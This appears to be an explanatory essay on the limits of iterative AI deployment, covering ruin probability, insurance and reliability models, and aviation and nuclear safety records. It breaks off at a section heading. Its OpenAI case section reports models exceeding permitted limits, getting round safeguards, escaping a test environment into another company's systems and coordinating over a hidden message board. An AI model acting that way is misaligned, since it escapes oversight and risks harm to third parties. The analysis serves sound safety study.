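# When trial and error stops being a safe strategy for deploying AI

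## What is trial and error in AI deployment, and why does it usually work?

Trial and error in AI deployment is the practice of releasing a system, observing its failures, fixing them and releasing it again. AI companies usually call it iterative deployment. Software firms have long worked this way, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made it an explicit principle of its safety policy. The main argument for it is that real use exposes faults that no laboratory test would find, and that early releases expose them while systems are still too weak for the faults to do much harm. The main worry is that a sufficiently powerful system might fail in a way that leaves nobody able to try again.

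### How the loop runs

Each round of trial and error begins with a release, which can mean opening a product to the public or giving a few dozen employees access to an internal version. The developer then watches what happens through user complaints, logs of the system's actions, automated monitors and reports from outside researchers. When something goes wrong, engineers look for the cause, which may lie in the model (the trained network that produces the system's behaviour), in the software around it, or in uses nobody planned for. They fix the problem by retraining the model, adding a filter, removing a permission or closing an abusive account, then release the corrected system. A careful developer also turns the failure into a test that every later version must pass.

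Suppose a chatbot states the wrong dose for a common medicine. A pharmacist notices and reports it. The developer finds that the model confuses two units, retrains it on corrected examples and adds questions about units to its tests. The first person to ask may have been harmed, but the fault is fixed for later users, and the developer knows to look for similar ones.

Trial and error works because deployment reveals problems that developers didn't know about beforehand. People use a widely available system in ways its makers never imagined, and tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Each failure does some harm but also gives developers information, which is usually worth it while the harm stays small.

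### Ruin, and how to count towards it

Ruin is a loss that leaves whoever suffers it unable to make further trials. Whether a loss counts as ruin therefore depends on who suffers it. A lawsuit that bankrupts a developer is ruin for that firm, but its competitors carry on and may learn from it. A disaster that led governments to permanently end AI development would be ruin for the industry, and human extinction would be ruin for humanity.

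In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that cannot be left once entered. Ruin is an absorbing state, but others are less severe. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, cannot take them back because anyone may have kept a copy, but it can still release other systems.

Reasoning about ruin over time means cutting the activity into steps. A step is one trial in the sequence: a release, a major update, or a fixed period of use such as a month. The ruin probability per step, written p_i for step i, is the chance that step i ends in ruin, given that the developer (or the industry, or humanity) has survived all the earlier steps:

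p_i = P(ruin at step i | no ruin in steps 1 to i − 1)

The probability has a subscript because it can change. Fixes should lower it, and more capable systems may raise it. The probability also means little unless the length of a step is specified, because a month of use carries a different amount of risk than a whole product generation.

### What has to be true of the failures

Trial and error makes a system safer only if its failures have five properties.

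1. Each failure is survivable, so that whoever runs the trials can run another one.
2. Somebody sees it in time. A hidden failure teaches nothing, and one that surfaces after a year may have done a year's damage.
3. It stays separate from other failures. If one fault strikes every copy of a system at once, or disables the safeguards along with the thing they guard, the people who should respond have to deal with all of it together.
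4. Somebody can repair it, which means correcting the system and also undoing or containing the damage.
5. It teaches something that holds for the next system as well as for the one that failed.

Survivability matters most, because an unsurvivable failure ends the sequence. If any of the other conditions isn't met, a survivable failure can become ruinous, or p_i can stay as high as before no matter how many rounds the developer completes.

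Ordinary software mostly has all five properties, largely because it is updated often and in small steps. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Small changes make the cause of a problem easier to find, and they keep each system similar enough to the last that earlier lessons still apply. Trager doubted that OpenAI could always work this way, because some of its systems might be very different from those it had already deployed.

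### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

In February 2023 OpenAI published its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It proposed to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each, to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. It argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt and to write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. It also said that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without feedback from deployed systems.

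In the same statement, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for instance because releases empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race. It did not specify how anyone would recognise such a shift.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) makes a fuller argument by contrasting two views of how AGI might arrive. In the discontinuous view, AI goes from toy problems to world-changing ones in a single leap. The systems before the leap are useful mainly for rehearsal, in which developers treat each one as if it were far more dangerous than it looks. In the continuous view, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the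 first view to the second, and that on the second view deployment aids safety.

The argument for trial and error depends on AI progress being continuous, so that lessons from one system hold for the next. Researchers dispute whether it is. OpenAI itself called insights from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future ones, and accepted that a model's risks might one day become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, it expected to test in secure settings, deploy only in constrained environments or to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

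### Brundage's objection

OpenAI's example of discontinuous thinking was its caution over GPT-2, a language model that it announced in February 2019 but at first withheld in full form for fear of malicious use. GPT-2 was weak by later standards. It could write several coherent paragraphs but then often drifted into nonsense, and the widespread misuse OpenAI feared never came. In a 2025 post, OpenAI originally called its caution "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power, and later softened the word to "outsized". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the original version at length.

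Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2 and objected in public. He pointed out that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each stage, which made it an early instance of iterative deployment. The caution was not based on a belief that AGI would arrive in a leap. The harmless outcome also doesn't show that the caution was excessive, given what anyone could have known in 2019.

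Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. According to Nolan, Brundage thought the passage portrayed concerns as alarmist and implied that developers should keep shipping unless they had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

The objection is only to one way of running iterative deployment. Under trial and error, much of the evidence of danger consists of failures. A developer that waits for such evidence before stopping will do tolerably well when failures are survivable, but this rule is useless against a ruinous failure because the evidence comes too late to prevent it. Mowshowitz reached a similar position while arguing for iterative deployment. He supported it for the models of early 2025, on condition that developers use it partly to work out when to stop. On this reading, GPT-2 was a success because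 OpenAI tested whether the model was harmless while it could still withdraw it.

### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the loop at work in detail. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and it exceeded its permitted limits in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. Many of the existing controls checked each action separately, but in a long task every action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

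OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Its engineers found that improving the model's results on those tests also made its behaviour safer in actual use. They also found that their models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, so they trained this model to retain them. They built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user, and made sessions easier for users to inspect.

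OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company gave no rates, and it noted that a replay does not reproduce the same misconduct every time. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

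OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is a fair reading, though some of what went right was luck.

The failures were survivable partly by design, since few people had access to the model and they used it under supervision. But the failures involved the model getting past its limits, so those limits don't fully explain why the failures were survivable. In one episode, a technical result that should have stayed inside the company became public, which was harmless because of what the model happened to be working on. In the replay, one of the actions that the safeguards missed would have disrupted other running work, but luckily it timed out. That was a near miss, a failure that could have been severe but happened to do little harm.

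Repair shows the same mixture. OpenAI could pause access to the model because it ran on OpenAI's own systems. In an earlier comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI said it had been able to disrupt hostile users of its models only because it had not released the weights widely. OpenAI also withdrew the public result quickly. Outsiders had already seen it and built on it, but fortunately nobody needed to undo that.

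OpenAI saw the failures in time because it was looking for them. It also helped that, in at least one incident, the model wrote openly in its reasoning that it was getting round a safeguard. This openness was partly by design. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company avoids supervising its models' written reasoning so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki adds that the company is becoming less and less able to rely on this method.

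The monitoring also had other gaps. In another July incident, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents involved had worked together for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

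OpenAI described no cases in which the long-running model's failures compounded one another, and limited use made such compounding less likely. But every session ran a model with the same tendency to persist, and OpenAI's account doesn't show that the company had taken steps to keep failures separate.

The case gives the least support to the assumption that lessons carry over to the next system. OpenAI repaired and redeployed the same model, so the lessons held for the model they came from. Tests built around earlier models had missed the new failures. In September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that this model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a gain that the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. A similar trait had returned, although this time OpenAI acted on it before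 release.

By then the company was changing its policy, much as the 2023 exit clause had provided for. In August it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Forlini reports that this was the first time it had paused parts of development over safety. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, which is much closer to Brundage's position than the 2025 post had been.

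### Bostrom's limit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the limiting case in *Existential Risks* (2002). He separated endurable risks, which victims can recover from or learn to live with, from terminal ones, which annihilate victims or cripple them irreversibly. A terminal risk to humankind as a whole is an existential risk, the equivalent of ruin for humanity. People learned to manage poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error, because these happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People must instead foresee these risks and be willing to make sacrifices to prevent them before the first disaster happens.

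OpenAI's 2023 policy is compatible with this, because running many small trials early is a way to avoid a single large one later, and Bostrom's point applies only to a trial that could be terminal. But nobody deciding on a release knows p_i for that step. The long-running model's failures were endurable, but OpenAI learned this only after they happened. Trial and error stops being usable somewhere between a chatbot that confuses two units and a system whose first serious failure is also the last, and developers have to find that boundary without crossing it.

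## How does a small chance of ruin add up, and can learning outrun it?

A developer that doesn't know p_i exactly can still use basic probability theory to work out how small it has to be, and how quickly it has to fall, for a long run of releases to be survivable. It is harder to find out how quickly real industries have learned.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

To get through two steps, a developer has to survive step 1 and then survive step 2. The chance of that is (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2), and each further step adds another factor. The chance of surviving n steps is therefore

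S_n = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

and the cumulative ruin probability is 1 − S_n. The formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent of each other, because each p_i is already the chance of ruin given survival up to that point.

Suppose p_i is 1% at every step. The chance of surviving 50 steps is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the cumulative ruin probability is about 39%. Adding up the fifty 1% risks gives 50%, which is too high because it counts risks at steps that a ruined developer never reaches. At 0.1% per step over 1,000 steps, the cumulative ruin probability is about 63%.

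Making each step ten times safer allows about ten times as many steps before the cumulative probability of ruin reaches a given level. That probability reaches one half after 69 steps if each step carries a 1% risk of ruin, and after 693 steps if each carries a 0.1% risk. If the risk per step, p_i, never falls, ruin is certain in the end, however small p_i is.

### How fast the risk has to fall

If fixes keep lowering p_i, the probability of ruin at step i, there may be some chance of surviving for ever. That chance exists exactly when every p_i is below 1 and the sum of p_i over infinitely many steps is finite.

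The proof uses the fact that 1 − p is at most e^(−p) for any probability p, so the chance of surviving n steps is at most e^(−(p_1 + … + p_n)). If the sum grows without limit, this bound shrinks to zero and ruin is certain. If the sum is finite, the remaining ruin probabilities add up to less than one half from some step onwards. The chance of ruin over those remaining steps is at most their sum, so anyone who reaches that step has a better than even chance of surviving for ever. The chance of reaching it is above zero, because that takes a finite number of steps, each with p_i below 1. The overall chance of surviving for ever is therefore also above zero.

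The table compares a constant 1% with three learning curves that start at 1%.

| Ruin probability at step i | Ruin within 50 steps | Within 1,000 | Within 1,000,000 | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% at every step | 39% | over 99.99% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 1%, then falling by a fifth each step | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% divided by i | 4.4% | 7.2% | 13.4% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the square root of i | 12% | 46% | practically 100% | 100% |

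A developer on any of the three learning curves would see steady progress. By step 100, p_i drops to 0.1% on the square-root curve, 0.01% on the 1%/i curve and a few parts in a trillion on the curve that falls by a fifth each step. The risks have a finite sum only on the last curve (1% ÷ 0.2 = 5%), so only that curve gives a positive chance of surviving for ever.

But the number of steps planned matters as well as the long-run limit. Ruin is eventually certain on the 1%/i curve, yet its probability reaches one half only after about 7 × 10^29 steps. For roughly the first 80 steps, this curve is slightly safer than the one that falls by a fifth each step. Someone planning 50 releases therefore has no reason to reject it because ruin is certain in the long run.

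Even when the sum of the p_i is finite, the risk near the start can be high. If p_i starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each step, the total chance of ruin is about 40%, roughly the same as for fifty steps at a constant 1%. Most of that risk comes in the first few steps, before anybody has learned much.

### What a reserve can absorb

Most losses are too small to ruin a developer on their own, and a developer with money, public trust and spare staff can absorb a number of them. The gambler's ruin problem is the standard model of this situation. A gambler starts with a reserve of r units and repeatedly bets one unit, winning with probability w and losing with probability 1 − w. A gambler with no money can't bet, so zero is an absorbing state.

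Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, solves this by looking at the first bet. Let V(r) be the chance of reaching some target fortune before hitting zero. After one bet the gambler has either r + 1 or r − 1 units, so

V(r) = w V(r + 1) + (1 − w) V(r − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each extra unit of reserve raises the gambler's chance of reaching the target by (1 − w)/w times as much as the unit before it did. Adding up these increases and letting the target go to infinity gives the chance of eventual ruin, which is ((1 − w)/w)^r if w is above one half. Otherwise ruin is certain, even in a fair game.

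Suppose the gambler wins 51% of the time. Even though the game favours the gambler, the chance of eventual ruin with a reserve of 10 units is (49/51)^10, or about 67%. With 100 units it is about 1.8%.

A gambler who survives tends to grow richer, by 0.02 units per bet on average, and a richer gambler is less likely to go broke soon. The ruin probability per step therefore falls fast enough to meet the finite-sum condition, even though the bets themselves never get safer.

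If each bet also carries a 0.1% chance of a loss bigger than any reserve the gambler could build up, the chance of ruin within 1,000 bets is at least 63%, whether the gambler started with 100 units or a million.

### The insurer's version

Insurers have a more realistic model, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903 and Harald Cramér later developed. An insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and vary in size around a mean m. The insurer charges somewhat more than it expects to pay out, so c = (1 + θ)λm, where θ is the safety margin.

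Lundberg's inequality, also known as the Cramér-Lundberg bound, puts the chance of eventual ruin at no more than e^(−Ru). R is the positive solution of

λ + cR = λ E[e^(RX)]

where X is the size of a claim and E means the expected value. Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, proves the bound one claim at a time: if it holds for ruin within n claims, then averaging over the timing and size of the next claim shows that it also holds for n + 1.

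Chen also gives an exact formula for the chance of ruin when claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which claims become rapidly rarer as they get larger. With a 10% safety margin, an insurer whose reserve is 10 times the average claim has about a 37% chance of eventual ruin. If the reserve is 100 times the average claim, the chance falls to about 0.01%.

The most useful result for present purposes concerns the largest possible claim. If no claim can exceed M, Chen shows that R is greater than ln(1 + θ)/M, which puts the chance of ruin below

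(1 + θ)^(−u/M)

So the insurer's safety depends on how large its reserve is relative to the largest single claim. With a 10% margin and a reserve 100 times the largest claim, the formula guarantees that the probability of ruin is below 0.01%. If the largest claim is ten times the reserve, the upper limit rises to about 99%, which is too high to be useful.

Insurers limit their risk of ruin by buying reinsurance. In an excess-of-loss contract, another company pays the part of a claim above an agreed limit, which caps the insurer's own loss. A developer can buy similar protection against bankruptcy, but no outside party could cover a loss that ruined humanity as a whole.

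R doesn't exist when claims are heavy-tailed, which means that very large ones are much more common than in an exponential distribution. The expected value in Lundberg's equation is then infinite for every positive R. For an important class of heavy-tailed claims, an extremely large total almost always comes from one enormous claim rather than a run of moderately bad luck. Mathematicians call this the principle of one big jump, and Beck, Blath and Scheutzow (2013) study it in *A new class of large claim size distributions*.

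A developer that has survived a hundred small failures has good evidence that it can survive the next small one. But if losses are heavy-tailed, ruin would most likely come from a single failure unlike any of those hundred.

### How fast engineers learn in testing

The mathematics does not determine which learning curve is realistic. Engineers have studied this question for decades as "reliability growth". The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the usual procedure, which is trial and error inside a test programme, with a retest after each fix to check that it worked and introduced no new fault.

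The best-known description of the results is the Duane model. If n(t) is the number of failures up to time t, then

n(t)/t = k t^(−α)

where k is a constant and α measures how fast the system improves. The exponent α is usually between 0.2 and 0.6. Larry Crow later noticed that a random process could represent the same pattern, as ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains. Engineers could then use standard statistical methods on it. (AMSAA is the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, where the method began.)

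In the Crow-AMSAA model, failures arrive at random at a rate that changes over time, and the expected number up to time t is k t^(1−α). The failure rate at time t is the slope of that curve, k(1 − α)t^(−α). When α is between 0 and 1, the rate keeps falling, but the expected number of failures grows without limit. Similarly, if the ruin probabilities p_i fall as a power of i no faster than 1/i, their sum is infinite, though at exactly 1/i it grows only logarithmically.

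Crow illustrated the model with a data set of 56 failures, for which a Duane fit gives n(t)/t = 0.640 t^(−0.283). Testing such a system ten times as long cuts its failure rate roughly in half but multiplies the total number of failures by about five.

The square-root curve in the table has an exponent of 0.5, towards the fast end of the usual range, and gives a 46% chance of ruin within 1,000 steps. With Crow's exponent of 0.283, the chance is about 86%. So if the probability of ruin per step fell only as fast as failure rates usually do in testing, learning would be too slow to keep the total chance of ruin low.

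That "if" is a big assumption, which holds when a fixed share of failures is ruinous, so that ruinous failures become rarer at the same pace as all the others. They may decline faster than that, because engineers work hardest on the failures that frighten them most. But they may also decline more slowly, because nobody can fix a ruinous failure after seeing it, and engineers have to learn about such failures from less serious ones.

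Improvement also may not follow the smooth curve. NASA's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* proposes that it happens in a short burst and then stops. In this account, engineers remove a handful of early faults, typically about six, during the first quarter to half of the test, and failures then continue at a constant rate. Of the paper's 14 data sets, nine showed rapid early improvement but still ended with substantial failure rates, and four showed no improvement.

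A ruin probability that drops quickly to 0.1% and then stays there is worse for long-run survival than the Duane model, because the risk is then constant, with a 50% chance of ruin every 693 steps. To keep the sum of the ruin probabilities finite, engineers must keep finding rarer and rarer faults, each of which takes longer to show up.

These models also describe one system in one round of testing. ReliaSoft notes that Crow-AMSAA is meant to track reliability within a test phase, not across phases. Lessons from one generation of AI may not all carry over to the next.

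### The airline record

Commercial aviation has done much better than the Duane model would suggest. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the risk of death per passenger boarding, which answers the question of how likely someone holding a boarding pass is to die on that flight. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives their worldwide figures:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
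| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. It kept falling at that pace even after the easy improvements had presumably been made. Fortune (2025), writing just after two fatal crashes in the United States, pointed out that the rate had not slowed. Barnett had already made the same point against the idea that some risk must be irreducible.

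If the risk at each step falls by a constant proportion, the risks add up to a finite total. For example, if p_i, the chance of ruin at step i, started at 1% and fell by 7% per step, the chance of ruin ever happening would be about 13%. So learning can reduce risk fast enough to keep ruin from becoming inevitable, and a large industry has kept up that pace for half a century.

Airlines had unusually good conditions for learning, however. A crash is ruin for the people on board, but the industry survives, and investigators can work out what went wrong before thousands of similar aircraft have the same accident. Barnett suggests that the improvement came from technology (such as collision-avoidance systems), extensive training and rigorous work by public agencies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

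But the lessons have not spread evenly across countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety record. In 2018–2022, the risk of death per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the group with the worst record as in the group with the best. The worst group was also improving by about a factor of two, but Barnett noted that its countries could in theory have caught up faster by applying lessons others had already learned.

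### The nuclear record

The nuclear industry has also learned from its accidents. After the chain reaction in a small experimental reactor in Idaho went out of control in the 1950s, designers had to ensure that a rise in power would tend to damp itself. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England led to the principle of putting several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, plants got full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions.

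In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette tried to measure what all this achieved. According to their summary of the analysis, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), they collected 216 accidents and incidents and compared their severity by cost in dollars. The number of accidents per reactor per year that cost more than $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped significantly after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. They expected the rate to stay at around 0.003, or just over one accident a year worldwide.

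Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's 2015 preprint of the same study, which covered 174 events from 1946 to 2014, found a clear decline in the rate before Chernobyl. The decline afterwards was too small to be statistically significant, and the rate appeared to have been stable since about 1990. The NASA data show a similar pattern of early improvement followed by a floor.

The costs changed in a more worrying way. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the distribution of costs developed a very heavy tail. The later costs fit a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a cost exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 0.6 (this α is unrelated to Duane's). At 0.55, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Chernobyl and the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 together cost nearly five times as much as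 the 173 other events in the cost comparison combined.

When α is below 1, the average cost is mathematically infinite, so no insurance premium would be high enough. In reality, something must limit the damage from one accident, but the expected loss then depends heavily on that limit. In the preprint, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and about $5.5 billion a year if the worst possible accident is ten times as costly.

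Wheatley and colleagues raise the possibility that safety measures caused the heavy tail, since better control of complex systems often suppresses small accidents but leads to occasional extreme ones. The evidence doesn't settle the question. They also suggest that plants began reporting more small accidents after 1979, which would have lowered the median without making anything safer, and the tail depends on a few very large events.

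The "dragon kings" of the title are disasters too large to fit the pattern of the smaller ones, perhaps because failures begin to cascade. In the preprint, four releases of radiation stood out this way, but only 15 were large enough to include in the test. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, later found a similar runaway regime in a much larger database of accident precursors, which makes it less likely that the preprint's result was a fluke.

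The study estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. It did not account for any improvements made in response to Fukushima, because too little time had passed to measure them.

A follow-up gives a more favourable picture. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) studied how often reactor cores suffer damage. Commercial plants had had only five such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), too few to show a trend, so the researchers also used near misses. They assigned each near miss a probability that it would have led to core damage, added up these probabilities and divided the total by the years of operation.

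On this measure, the core damage frequency of US reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The reactor industry's safety models give similar figures. But the method counts only near misses that somebody recognised, and it may not fully capture accidents beyond what the designers planned for. The historical frequency was higher in Japan, where earthquakes had caused several of the worst events.

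The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Engineers made a known kind of accident much rarer, but there is little sign that they limited how bad the worst accident could be. Making accidents rarer greatly benefits a society that can absorb one like Fukushima. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate that the average cost of accidents per unit of electricity is several times lower for nuclear power than for fossil fuels. But if the worst accident were ruinous, its frequency would matter far more than its contribution to average costs.

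### When use grows faster than safety

The survival formula requires the risk per step, but Barnett's figures are per boarding and the nuclear figures are per reactor. If a step is a year of use and each use fails independently of the others, the year's risk is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the risk per use, as long as the result is small. Total risk over all years therefore stays bounded only if risk per use falls faster than use grows.

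Suppose the risk of ruin per use falls by 7% a year, the airlines' pace. If use grows by 5% a year, the total risk each year still falls by about 2% a year, and its sum over all future years is finite. If use grows by 8% a year, the total risk rises each year. At about 7.5% growth, the improvement cancels the growth, so the risk stays the same every year and ruin is certain in the end.

The early nuclear industry shows how an industry's growth can hide improvements in its safety. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports an average of 0.55 incidents a year worldwide before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year after that. The number of reactors in operation grew sharply until about 1990, so total incidents could rise even as the rate per reactor fell.

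The same arithmetic applies to today's safer reactors. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 400 reactors would have one core damage accident every 25 years on average. If engineers made each reactor ten times safer and the world built ten times as many, the average interval would still be 25 years.

AI developers can expand use much faster than airlines or power companies, because running another copy of a finished model takes only more computing power. If use of a system doubled every year, the risk of ruin per use would have to fall by more than half each year for the total yearly risk to fall, whereas airlines needed about a decade for each halving of risk.

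## Should the risk be averaged over time or across many cases?

The survival formula follows one developer through many steps. Companies and governments more often judge a risky decision by its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. This is an ensemble average, meaning the average result across many separate cases at one time. A time average is the average result for a single case over many steps. When losses compound, a gamble with an excellent ensemble average can have a disastrous time average.

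### A coin that makes the average gambler rich

The standard example is from physicist Ole Peters's *The infamous coin toss*. A gambler with $100 tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the gambler's current wealth and tails takes away 40%. If a huge number of people each toss once, half end up with $150 and half with $60, so the mean is $105. The mean keeps growing by 5% each round.

A single gambler who keeps playing does much worse. Heads then tails turns $100 into $150 and then $90, and tails then heads also leads to $90. A long run contains about as many heads as tails, so the gambler typically loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

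After 100 rounds the mean is $100 × 1.05^100, or about $13,150. The median gambler, who gets 50 heads and 50 tails, has $100 × 0.9^50, or about 52 cents. Only about 14% of gamblers have more than they started with. More than half of the expected value comes from the roughly one gambler in 60,000 who gets at least 71 heads. Even a thousand gamblers who shared their winnings at the end would usually get far less than $13,150 each.

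Peters calls a quantity ergodic when its ensemble average equals its time average, and his research programme is known as ergodicity economics. Whether the averages agree depends on how the gamble repeats. Suppose the gambler wins $50 or loses $40 on every toss, whatever their wealth, and starts with enough money to cover a bad run. After 100 tosses, the mean and median gains are both $500. Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), call this additive repetition, as opposed to the multiplicative repetition of the original coin. They point out that people can choose which gamble to play but not how it repeats.

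### Adding ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, makes a similar comparison between a hundred people who gamble for one day each and one person who gambles for a hundred days. If one of the hundred goes bust, the others can still play, but a lone gambler who goes bust on day 28 can't play on day 29. With a 1% chance of going bust each day, about one of the hundred will lose everything, while the lone gambler has a 63% chance of doing so.

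Suppose that each deployment multiplies the value of what a developer has built by 1.1 with 99% probability, and by 0 otherwise. The expected value grows by a factor of 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 per deployment. After 100 deployments it is about 5,000 times the starting value, but the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A developer that survives has about 13,800 times the starting value. From the 69th deployment onwards, the median result is zero. After 1,000 deployments, the expected value is about 10^37 times the starting value, and the chance of having survived is about 1 in 23,000.

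People who play Peters's coin game can see their money shrinking and quit while they still have some, but a developer in the 1.1-or-0 gamble sees 10% growth at every step until the one where they lose everything.

### Who collects the average?

Sometimes a real person receives the ensemble average. Suppose an investor owns an equal stake in each of 100 firms that play the 1.1-or-0 gamble and fail independently. After 100 steps, about 37 firms are left, and the investor's holding is worth roughly 5,000 times its original value. The expected value was a good forecast for this investor, but someone who worked at only one of the firms would probably have lost their job.

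Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, accept averaging across many cases (an ensemble average) when people pool and share the results. Much AI deployment is like this. If a thousand clinics use AI systems to draft letters and one clinic's system fails badly, the damage is limited to that clinic. The other 999 still benefit, as long as the same fault doesn't affect them all at once. A health service that runs all the clinics can reasonably judge the risk by the average across them.

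The answer depends on the size of the loss. When a failure would ruin only one AI firm, the risk can be averaged across firms, so society can let each firm take gambles that would be reckless for society as a whole. If the whole AI industry were ruined, even an investor who owned every AI firm would suffer, though society would still have its other industries. When a failure could ruin humanity, the risk should be averaged over time, because humanity goes through successive frontier systems, the most capable of their time, on a single path, and there is no second civilisation whose gains could offset the loss.

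This difference may not appear in a firm's own calculations. Its shareholders can lose at most what they invested, so a disaster for humanity would cost them no more money than an ordinary bankruptcy.

The coin is also much simpler than AI development. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses it to explain why past data may fail to predict future behaviour, but warns that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The gambler can work out the time average before playing because the odds are known and never change, but nobody can do that for a series of AI systems whose risks are unknown and changing.

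### Staking only a part

A gambler can often avoid the worst of these results by staking less. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much to stake when a favourable bet repeats many times. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which also maximises its long-run growth rate. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains that this fraction is 2w − 1 in a double-or-nothing game that the gambler wins with probability w. Someone who wins 60% of the time would stake 20% of their wealth on each bet.

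For Peters's coin, the Kelly fraction is one quarter. Heads then multiplies total wealth by 1.125 and tails multiplies it by 0.9, so wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round. After 100 rounds the median gambler has about $186 instead of 52 cents. Anyone who stakes more than half of their wealth each time will lose money in the long run.

Partial stakes make an even bigger difference in the 1.1-or-0 gamble. The Kelly fraction there is 89%, so a failure can't destroy the remaining 11%. If exactly one of 100 deployments fails, a developer who staked everything each time ends up with nothing, while one who always held back 11% ends up with about 510 times the starting value. That total includes the failure, which destroyed 89% of what the second developer had at the time.

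Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, notes that Kelly bettors who never borrow can't go bankrupt if money is infinitely divisible, because they never stake everything, but they can still lose most of their money. He describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage to the bettor. In 166 runs the bettor's money grew more than a hundredfold, but in the worst run $1,000 shrank to $18.

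An AI developer can stake only part of what it has by limiting a deployment so that even the worst failure leaves enough to rebuild from. Capping the damage from each failure at a fixed amount also changes how the gamble repeats, which Peters and Gell-Mann treat as given. It moves the gamble some way from multiplicative repetition, where each loss takes a share of what remains, towards additive repetition, where the size of a loss doesn't depend on what remains. Neither method works if a failure could spread to what the developer held back.

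### The precautionary principle of Taleb and co-authors
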